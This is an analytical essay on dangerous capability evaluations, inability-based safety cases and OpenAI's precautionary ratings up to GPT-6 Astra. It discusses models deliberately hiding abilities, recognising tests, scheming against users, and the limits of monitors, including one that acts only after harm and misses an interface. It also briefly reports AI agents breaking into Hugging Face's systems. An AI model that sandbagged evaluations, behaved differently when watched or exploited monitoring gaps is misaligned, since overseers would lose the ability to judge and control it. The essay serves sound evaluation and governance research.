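How much an empty campaign proves also depends on how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models. If it succeeds against dangerous models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 85% of the time, five empty campaigns are weaker evidence than one empty campaign of the sharper kind. Developers usually report only how often their attacks succeed, which isn't enough to tell the two kinds of campaign apart. These percentages are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure them on any real procedure.

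To measure the first of the two rates, the detection rate, evaluators can use a *positive control*, which is a reference model known to have the capability. They run the whole procedure on it and count how often they find the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate, and without it nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

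A positive control is an experiment with its own margin of error. If evaluators find the capability in ten runs out of ten, the calculation behind the 0.57% figure gives a 95% lower bound of 74% on their detection rate. After one campaign that doesn't find the capability, a cautious reader should therefore cut the odds that the model has it by a factor of only about four, even if the procedure never gives a false alarm. Ten runs on a reference model are also a lot of work when each is an expert campaign lasting days.

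The reference model must also resemble the one under test. If the new model recognizes the test and holds back, the measured rate is too high. Evaluators may also have no control for an ability that no earlier model has had. Barnett and Thiergart raise a related problem for fine-tuning, which evaluators might use to make a model show an ability it is hiding. Fine-tuning needs examples, and nobody has examples of, say, a type of security vulnerability that humans haven't discovered.

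### How often a model does something, and whether it can

A harm rate measures how often a model does something harmful, whereas a dangerous capability evaluation tests whether the model can do it at all. A model that gives correct instructions for a weapon once in ten thousand requests has a very low harm rate but still has the capability. An attacker who learns which request works gets the instructions every time.

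On this second question, Kaur remarks that if testers reproduce a harmful output using a procedure with a 1% false positive rate, the odds that the model has the ability rise a hundredfold. A test with no failures leaves the odds almost unchanged, "whatever *n* is", because a capable model would also give a clean result nearly every time.

This is right for passive prompts but too strong as a general rule, as Kaur's own formula for campaigns shows. Suppose a campaign finds the ability in 90% of the models that have it and never reports it in a model that lacks it. One campaign that finds nothing then cuts the odds that the model has the ability tenfold. A capability test that finds nothing can therefore be good evidence that the ability is absent, but the strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate, and adding prompts to a procedure that seldom brings the ability out achieves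 very little.

Repeating a good campaign also helps less than the formula suggests, because campaigns that use the same method have the same blind spots. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a team's tools can't bring out the ability in this model. A capable model then has at least a one-in-five chance of passing every repetition, so no number of repetitions can cut the odds that the model is capable by more than a factor of five. The regulator who needed a factor of a hundred could not reach it this way. Repeating the original buffer-overflow test on GPT-4 Turbo would probably have kept producing scores near 5%, although better scaffolding produced 100%. *Frontier Lag* cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools often succeed with them, so one in five may be too low for a team that tests models without tools.

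Evaluators also make few attempts at each task. In OpenAI's cyber range, GPT-5.4 Thinking had sixteen attempts at each of fifteen network scenarios, and in four of them every attempt failed. If the attempts were independent, sixteen failures in a row give a 95% upper bound of 17% on the chance of success per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who tried fifty times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

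### Two kinds of upper bound

Kaur writes that a clean result establishes an upper bound, while Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that evaluations cannot establish one. They mean different quantities. Kaur's bound applies to the harm rate under one procedure, with prompts like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart mean a limit on what the model could do under any procedure, including procedures that use scaffolding nobody has built yet.

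They add that even the lower bound set by a successful test applies first to the test's own conditions. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly should do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real attacks differ from test questions, and the model may do better in the real world.

They give two main reasons for the claim that there is no upper bound. First, there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have got the most out of a model. Second, a model may learn during use. If it lacks only one of the skills for a dangerous task, it might pick up that skill from material in its prompt, so a set of narrow failures doesn't show that the whole task is out of reach. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more mildly that, because performance depends so much on the examples and prompts, it is difficult to prove with high confidence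 that a system cannot perform a dangerous task.

The milder version seems closer to the truth. Barnett and Thiergart infer from the lack of a principled elicitation method that a model's failure on a test is not strong evidence of inability. But evaluators only need to know how often their procedure would miss an ability that mattered, not the most that a model can do, and a positive control gives an estimate of that rate. The estimate is never a guarantee. For misuse it may not have to be, since Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators then need to consider only what human attackers could elicit. They are much more worried about a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator had elicited.

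### A model that hides what it can do

If a capable model deliberately fails a task in every trial, its results are identical to an incapable model's, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and more trials don't change it. The central argument of *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) is that an evaluation record can't show that a model lacks a property, because a model hiding that property would leave the same record.

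Seth and Sankarapu use the term *audit gap* for the difference between the access to a model that a law's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent verifiers can get. They measure both on a five-step scale: querying the model, reading its documentation, inspecting some of its internals, full access, and access by state officials with legal powers. Under California's SB 53, for example, developers report on their assessment of catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu argue that claims in these reports, such as the absence of hidden objectives, need evidence from inside the model, while verifiers have only its outputs and the developer's documents. They found some gap in all of the main laws and guidelines they examined. Their ratings rest partly on judgment, and they checked only four of their 21 entries against the primary legal texts.

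Their claim is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present, and often enough to set bounds on narrow capabilities. They deny that such tests can show that a model has no hidden objectives, that it isn't deceptive, or that its catastrophic capabilities stay below some limit. Dangerous capability evaluations fall between these groups, because evaluators usually argue for a broad claim, such as "this model can't run a catastrophic cyberattack", by collecting claims that look like narrow bounds, such as "this model can't exploit this class of bug".

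Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formalises the argument about hiding abilities in terms of which inputs an agent can tell apart. If a model can't tell apart two inputs that the evaluator distinguishes, it must answer both in the same way and will get at least one wrong, so it can't fake the distinction. A model that draws every distinction the evaluator draws could give exactly the answers of a weaker model, and the evaluator would see no difference. To show from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability, a safety case must therefore assume that the model cooperates. The theorem shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that any present model could work one out, and a clumsy imitation may still be detectable.

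Mahran's argument also applies to tests for whether a model is hiding its ability. A test that does well on models trained to hide their ability may only be detecting low scores, which models that really are weak also have. Evaluators should therefore also run it on a genuinely weak model with about the same apparent ability. That model corresponds to the acceptable model in Kaur's formula.

Seth and Sankarapu propose also using evidence from inside the model. They cite research in which linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. If those rates held for a new model, a probe that raised no alarm would cut the odds of deception by a factor of about 20 to 100. But the rates come from scenarios that researchers built, and Seth and Sankarapu say such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. Mahran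 adds that a probe can't prove absence if it gives the same result for two different internal states.

### Adding a margin

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reply to Barnett and Thiergart that decision-makers should treat scores as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. Whether such a margin can justify clearing a model or only provides earlier warnings depends on where it comes from.

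Taken literally, a test score shows only that a model can do at least this much, which would also be true of any stronger model. Even a low score doesn't rule out danger, so someone who relies on this lower bound alone can warn that a model is dangerous but can never conclude that it is safe. Suppose that a score of 60% on some test marks real danger, and a developer adds a margin by acting at 40%. Warnings come earlier, but a model that scores 35% still gets released without extra safeguards. That decision assumes that better elicitation would not have raised the score by 25 points. This assumption is an upper bound on the model's capability, and somebody has to justify it.

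In Bowen and colleagues' scheme, a model that shows no dangerous capabilities and reliably refuses dangerous requests is "likely safe" even for release as open weights, which lets anyone download and modify it. Their worked example uses about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry and supposes that 60% accuracy is too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%, and they suggest both might be safe to release openly. They say the numbers only illustrate the method and repeat that tests give lower bounds on capability. Still, the example includes no safety margin below the 60% threshold, and nobody can withdraw open weights if the test turns out to have underestimated the model.

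A developer could justify a margin with positive controls, or with records of how far scores have risen after release as users found better methods. For GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, the margin would have had to be 95 points. Developers that use margins have not generally provided this evidence. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with a safety buffer and says it may test more often or adjust the alert level if progress outpaces the buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 50% on whether its elicitation matches what attackers would attempt, because it stated an intention but did not show that its tests were thorough enough.

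The reply works much better as an argument for caution, which doesn't require anyone to show that a model is weak. Barnett and Thiergart themselves recommend red lines far more conservative than reliable tests would need, with a commitment to halt development when a model crosses one. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls the gap between a developer's score and what others might elicit the best argument for restricting access, since a provider that can't bound the danger has good reason to control who uses the model. It also recommends that providers publish each score as a lower bound, along with the elicitation conditions, and do their elicitation before release if they will have no control afterwards, as with open weights.

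### The four questions

Kaur concedes that the harm rates are assumptions, that the detection rate depends on a reference model that may be a poor stand-in, and that the rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate. Kaur also says that an adaptive testing method would overturn the result for rare harms if the effort it required grew more slowly than the harm's rarity.

Because testing has limits, the paper relies on evidence other than benchmarks for rare and catastrophic harms. Kaur suggests interpretability findings and trials of how much a model helps people, but leaves calculating their weight to later work. Such evidence could remain valid even if a benchmark is faulty, provided that a model hiding its abilities can't undermine both at once.

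The third question, which result would have changed the decision, has an unusually exact answer. Before the test, a developer can fix the costs, the starting odds and the harm rate, and calculate how many clean trials would justify release. For the rarest harms, no feasible number of clean trials would be enough. If a developer cites a clean result anyway as a reason to release such a model, it is relying on other grounds, even if it doesn't state them.

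Nobody has released a model based on this calculation, so there is nothing yet to report on the fourth question. Testing the calculation would take many releases, because a procedure with a 90% detection rate should miss one capable model in ten, and a single miss wouldn't show that the rate was wrong. If developers published their detection rates before release, outsiders could eventually compare the number of misses with the number those rates predicted. Seth and Sankarapu have similarly committed to substantially revising their own view if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models.

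## Safety cases that argue a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe

A developer who releases a model because it failed a set of dangerous tasks needs to argue that the test results hold in the real world. Developers usually do this with an *inability argument*, which is all or part of a safety case and aims to show that the model is too weak to cause the harm in question. For some years companies made this argument without writing it down. Lawrence Chan of METR said in early 2025, in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, that they implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify releases. By then several groups of researchers had written the argument out, and many of the steps in their versions depend on the tests.

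### Four reasons to expect no catastrophe

*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, sorts the reasons for trusting an AI system into four kinds, which it illustrates with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), if he is in jail (control), if he does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). For AI, control means restrictions such as monitoring, trustworthiness means that the model reliably behaves as intended, and deference means accepting the judgment of another AI system that has proved credible. A complete case has to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period stays below an agreed limit, such as 0.1%. Clymer and his co-authors expect developers to rely on inability first and on the other three as models become more powerful.

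An inability argument is an argument that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if somebody published it, removed every restriction and supplied plenty of computing power. It therefore depends little on what other people do. Anthropic, which published three sketches of future safety cases in 2024, thought that lack of capability was "probably" the cleanest argument that the models of the time would not cause a catastrophe. If its early-warning tests did not trigger, the company treated that as essentially an argument that the model did not need the next level of safeguards.

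### The argument laid out for a cyberattack

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out how the argument applies to cyberattacks. They came from UK AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The researchers put no number on the risk because they thought tying test scores to one would suggest a precision that nobody has. Below this claim, they split cyberattacks into conventional ones, which evaluators know well enough to test for, and novel ones, which nobody can list beforehand. Only the conventional branch relies on tests. For the novel branch, the developer would watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if any appeared, and take the model offline in an emergency.

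The conventional branch divides into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and the danger is that the model raises this person's ability to that of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher. Developers can't test every combination, so under the template they start with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those probably won't enable anything worse. UK AISI's finding that models perform unevenly across cybersecurity weakens this reasoning, because the attacks that are easiest for people may not be the easiest for a model.

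The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. To set the pass mark, evaluators would ideally have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only internet search. The claim fails if the model brings a non-expert up to the apprentices' score. In some experiments people would use the model through a chat window, and in others it would work as an agent with tools, since an attacker who builds such an agent may achieve more than one who only chats.

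Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning the gold standard for eliciting a model's capabilities. Red teamers solve the proxy tasks themselves, and the developer trains the model on their solutions. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. But it may be able to solve the tasks in a way the solutions did not show, the training may have gone wrong, the examples may have been too few or too similar, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. Clymer and colleagues concede that nobody understands these conditions well. Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools and training data until the remaining failures no longer look accidental and further effort brings little gain.

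If the scores stay below the apprentice level in every set-up, and independent reviewers find no errors, the results support the claim. The last element is a margin of safety, which Clymer and colleagues illustrate with cyber tasks of increasing difficulty. If the model manages only an easy version, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and a real attack carried out unaided. The margin must cover both better scaffolding and whatever the model learns after release. In the researchers' example, a model trained on hundreds of conversations with biology professors works out steps toward a biological weapon that it did not know before.

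Goemans and colleagues also list *defeaters*, reasons that would undermine a step in the case if they were true. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may have gaps. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly. A state may own a private collection of vulnerabilities that would train the model better than anything the evaluators have, and attackers may keep improved techniques to themselves. For the last two problems, Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds, which again rely on the margin. The case also assumes, without evidence, that the evaluators have checked every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and thought of every main cause of poor elicitation.

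### A strong argument for weak models

Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument "strong" for the maximum confidence it could provide, meaning that it could bring catastrophic risk below acceptable levels without other arguments. They rate it "weak" for scaling to more powerful systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy, measured by value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list, such as earning enough on the internet to keep copying itself. The argument will therefore probably fail for the systems that developers most want to build.

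The "strong" rating applies to the whole argument, and the test results are only one part of it. The argument also depends on the premises that the proxies are well chosen, that fine-tuning brings out what the model can do, that the model will stay weak after release, and that the red team can match real attackers. A developer can therefore consistently hold that test results are insufficient and that a case built on them is enough. However, most of the added premises are reasons to trust the test results, and none of them would protect anyone if the tests were wrong.

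Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats each claim as simply true or false, and they suggest attaching probabilities. Suppose a case depends on five independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each. The chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If the limit on the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, then even with no risk when all five are true, the chance of catastrophe if at least one is false must be below about 0.4%. The inability argument doesn't support that figure, so support would have to come from safeguards or from a general belief that catastrophes are hard to cause.

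*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability case but warns that it is not claiming such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

### Which assumptions anyone can justify today

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed in *Declare and Justify* that regulators require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind any safety case based on evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. For existing models, they identify three main assumptions and assess them separately for misuse by people and for harm a model causes on its own.

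| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps justifiable, but difficult for attackers with a state's resources | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous task | Potentially justifiable, if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do | No clear way to justify it |
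| Evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps justifiable, if evaluators have better access than the public | No clear way to justify it |

Barnett and Thiergart suggest that the assumption could perhaps be justified with enough work, but they don't say that any developer has done so. The second assumption is very demanding because it requires that a model can't succeed at the real task without succeeding on the proxy. If there is another way to do the harm, failing the proxy shows little. A model that can't find software vulnerabilities might still write convincing phishing messages, so the cyber template would need a separate risk model for phishing.

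The third assumption is probably the easiest to justify for misuse. Evaluators can fine-tune the model and work with a version that has had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. All three assumptions seem possible to justify today for amateurs using a closed model. They are doubtful for state attackers, and nobody has shown how to defend them for autonomous models.

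Developers also use tests on today's models to decide whether it is safe to train the next one. They look for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could track what goes into a new model, such as computing power, data and improved methods, if developers reported honestly. They are much more skeptical about forecasting dangerous abilities from precursors, because nobody has rigorously shown that the precursors must appear first, has a method for predicting how much further training separates a precursor from the danger, or has a track record of accurate forecasts.

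They think development should stop if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. They also think developers should probably run evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions, as long as nobody cites the results as evidence of safety. Those results could still warn of danger.

### What a safety buffer has to cover

Google DeepMind uses a safety buffer to allow for capability gains between tests. In the company's 2025 account, Shah and colleagues measure the buffer in months or in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in methods. They set the pass mark below the capability threshold by the size of the buffer, so a model that passes should still be below the threshold at the next assessment.

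Suppose a test runs from 0 to 100, a score of 60 marks real danger, and new models have been gaining three points a month. If the developer assesses them every four months, it has to act when a model scores 48. If progress speeds up to six points a month, the developer has to act at 36, or keep the threshold at 48 and assess every two months. These thresholds allow only for progress between tests, so they would have to be lower still to allow for poor elicitation.

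*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Google DeepMind only 10% for how it decides the frequency of its tests, because the company's framework describes neither the buffer nor what determines the frequency. Barnett and Thiergart raise the more basic objection that the precursor and the dangerous ability might arrive together, in which case no buffer would be wide enough.

Wider buffers also put heavier safeguards on more models that may turn out to be harmless. Safeguards can block beneficial uses and slow development, so Shah and colleagues want to apply heavier ones only where the risk justifies them.

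### One branch, one kind of evidence

Without the test results, the cyber template has no support for its claim about conventional attacks, because the risk models, proxy tasks and thresholds serve only to interpret the scores. The developer would still monitor for novel attacks and might happen to detect a conventional one, but the case doesn't rely on this. The top claim requires both branches to hold, so neither is a backup for the other. A backup would be separate evidence for the same claim, such as safeguards that would stop a conventional attack even if the model were capable of one.

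The monitoring branch also has defeaters. Harm may come faster than anyone can respond, especially if the weights are public, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises this branch for supporting the claim of no novel risk directly with evidence, without an argument in between. That argument would have to show that the developer would respond before serious harm occurs, which the defeater about speed calls into question.

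### The objection from safety engineering

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment followed. AI researchers cite that record as a reason to use safety cases for AI. Feakins and colleagues argue that these researchers leave out much of what the older industries do. A traditional safety case starts with the earliest design decisions and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release, and their evidence that a system is safe is that the developer could not find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues say aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

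For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, they would ask what the developer can do at each stage. The developer can limit the dangerous material in the training data, train the model to refuse, add guardrails and then record the remaining risk. A responsible person must accept that risk or pay to reduce it further. In a safety case like this, a capability test is one of several pieces of evidence.

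The criticism is strongest for the period before release. It is less fair afterwards, because Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a safety case and withdraw approval if new evidence invalidates it, and the cyber template includes a procedure for revising the case. The comparison with aircraft is also limited. Engineers can calculate what a wing will bear before they build it, whereas Barnett and Thiergart note that AI developers don't know what a system can do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then". Careful development therefore can't replace the test, but it can give an independent reason to expect the model to do poorly on it. For example, a developer that has filtered dangerous biology out of the training data has some grounds for thinking that the model lacks that knowledge, even if the developer did a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities.

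### When other safeguards support the case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse an inability argument in a different setting. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 model. Their main concern was scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against the people using it. Google DeepMind had already published an inability case in which it argued that its models lacked the stealth and awareness of their own situation needed to scheme.

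Google's case did not transfer well to RobotCorp. It covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and it ruled out harm on a scale that reviewers took to mean more than a billion dollars, while RobotCorp wanted to keep damage below ten million dollars. Barrett and colleagues say Google's case was arguably a control case, since it assumed that people were supervising the model. They redesigned RobotCorp's plan so that only the product development team would use the agent, with monitoring of its code and ways to shut down affected robots. They kept Google's argument as one supporting branch.

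They then listed 18 defeaters. Eleven concern the inability branch, four the controls and three the structure of the case. One is that both main claims in the inability branch rest on the same kind of proxy test. Another is that a model might recognize the tests and change its behaviour, and a third is that tools and memory might make the model stealthier than it was when tested. The human baselines were also noisy, and the comparison between model and humans was reversed on two of the five tasks.

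Barrett and colleagues write that many of the defeaters "would be fatal for an inability argument alone" but matter less here because the case relies heavily on controls. The clearest example is a model that recognizes when it is being tested. They rate this as a serious problem for the inability branch and inapplicable to the control branches. They see "a strong case" for removing the inability branch and intend to do so in a future version.

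This doesn't show that the controls would work. Barrett and colleagues also rate two of the four control defeaters as serious, and neither is resolved. The agent might act faster than its overseers can respond, and the controls might be open to *common-cause failure*, where one condition disables several protections. The controls existed only on paper, and the imaginary company decided to invest in developing them rather than deploy the agent. The exercise also concerned scheming, whereas Goemans and colleagues think deliberate underperformance is less relevant when the worry is misuse by people, so an inability branch may stay useful longer in a cyber case like theirs.

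### What "necessary" means without the inability branch

A developer who stops arguing that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe still needs dangerous capability evaluations. A control argument has the same structure as an inability argument, but the developer claims that the model and its users can't get around the restrictions in place. To support that claim, someone has to find out what the model can do against those restrictions. Chan told Transformer that the argument would shift to "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard". Barrett and colleagues still want AI developers to publish capability evaluations, so that customers can judge how capable a model their controls must withstand.

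The justification reading therefore still holds, but the tests now help determine how strong the safeguards must be, rather than showing that the model needs none.

Capability evaluations might be unnecessary if a developer could show that a model was trustworthy, meaning that it would not cause harm in any setting. Barrett and colleagues know of no such case. Anthropic's 2024 sketches dealt with a related problem, a hypothetical model that might be able to sabotage its own evaluations. In one sketch, researchers identify and monitor patterns of internal activity linked to deception. They also manipulate the model's internal state to make it confident that nobody is monitoring it, and check whether its scores on capability tests rise. This experiment still needs a capability test, and Anthropic thought that none of its three sketches fully dealt with sabotage.

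### Shlegeris's prediction

In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He had some reason to expect this, because by September 2024, two months after the release of a set of biology tests called Lab-Bench, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory protocols, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

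The GPT-5.4 system card, published a little over a year after the prediction, supports it on cybersecurity but not on AI self-improvement, where OpenAI still made an inability argument. Google DeepMind had also published its inability case on scheming in 2025. The prediction was therefore too broad as a claim about all inability arguments.

The definition of failure also matters. Transformer wrote that inability arguments would fail because models would be able to take dangerous actions. GPT-5.4 shows that an inability argument can fail earlier, as soon as the developer can no longer rule the capability out. In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues wrote that inability arguments would probably stop being viable for the most capable systems, citing the stealth of OpenAI's agents in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is close to what Shlegeris predicted, but later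 than he expected and limited to the strongest models.

### The four questions

These safety cases are unusually specific about their weaknesses. Goemans and colleagues state what could defeat individual steps of the argument and which claims have no evidence, so critics can see which parts to examine first.

Because the tests have limits, these safety cases add reasoning, a safety margin and monitoring after release. If the tests were wrong, the reasoning would be wrong too, and the margin would help only if it were larger than the error. Monitoring could still work, though the cyber template includes it to catch other attacks.

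A score at the apprentice level on either set of challenges would change the decision in the cyber template. But an inability case can reward poor testing, because less effort on elicitation produces lower scores, which make the model look safer. Barnett and Thiergart's second ground for stopping, inadequate justification, would remove that reward, because a developer could fail for insufficient elicitation whatever the model scored.

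The cyber template doesn't describe an actual model and RobotCorp is fictional, so neither has a release to check. Auditors could start to build a record by revoking approval when new evidence invalidates a safety case, as Clymer and colleagues advise. If they published their reasons, outsiders could see which assumptions fail most often.

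## OpenAI's precautionary ratings, from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm often can't show that the model is dangerous either. OpenAI has been in this situation several times since mid-2025, and each time it has given the model the higher danger rating and added the corresponding safeguards. In practice this is a conservative default, and its value depends on when OpenAI considers a case doubtful and on what the higher rating obliges it to do.

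### From scores to ratings

OpenAI rates its models under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds in each, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known pathogen, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

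Every model the policy covers goes through automated tests before release. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed beforehand that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't and needs no further action, or ask for slower work such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

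A High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and security controls to protect the model's weights during development. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before using it on a large scale inside the company. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the security controls. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The policy requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

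These rules leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard "super vague", since it would sound right for any level of danger. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival.

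The main text of the policy does not say that OpenAI will treat a model as High whenever it can't rule High out. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how it complies with laws in California and the EU. As an example of its safety margins, the company reports that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold that it was unable to rule out, even without direct evidence. It does not promise there to do this every time.

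### Two High ratings without proof of danger

In its April 2025 policy, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. It stopped relying on this inability argument for biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

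According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI outlined its preparations in June 2025, when its models were approaching the threshold. It planned stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls. The policy asks for such preparations to start whenever a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision.

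OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It again said that it lacked definitive evidence of the capability but could not rule it out, and it applied the same reasoning to GPT-5.4 a month later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layered safeguards: training the model to refuse, classifiers that look for abuse while the model is in use, and later detection and disruption of attackers. The company has strengthened these safeguards with each launch since February.

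OpenAI had already rated both models High when it released them. This is consistent with its policy, which allows the release of a High-rated model if the safeguards are in place. So neither case is much evidence of how OpenAI behaves when a rating would delay or block a release.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still unreleased. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. It added isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring whenever Astra acted through tools. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

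The policy calls for a halt to work on a Critical model, and OpenAI paused only part of the work. A charitable reading is that the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and that OpenAI was specifying them as it went. But the 2025 policy had also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described that update as a future step and said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework. On 28 September, after Astra's release, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI tightened its controls a great deal in August, but it had published no Critical standard that outsiders could compare them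 with.

On 1 September OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to saying that Astra met the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training, and in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and then recalled a different one that worked. The company therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown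 vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra real software in a laboratory and supervised it without offering any ideas. It broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. When the experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, it gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

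This is strong evidence of danger, and much more direct than a quiz score. It still falls a little short of the definition, which refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one of its test suites, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. So the Critical rating is also partly precautionary, though far less so than the earlier High ratings.

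### The terms of release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying that it could not rule out Critical. The main restriction was on who could use the model's advanced cyber skills. At first only a small group of testers could use them, and a programme for vetted defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Under standard safeguards, Astra completes 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue.

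OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that appears to exceed the user's instructions. According to the system card, the monitor runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor stops the task, and it does not cover one of the interfaces developers can use to access Astra.

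OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the computing it monitors. These measures also delayed parts of Astra's training and held back OpenAI's largest planned training run until 28 August, though some of the delay came from a pause in training after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber concerns, and reported that OpenAI would eventually release Astra.

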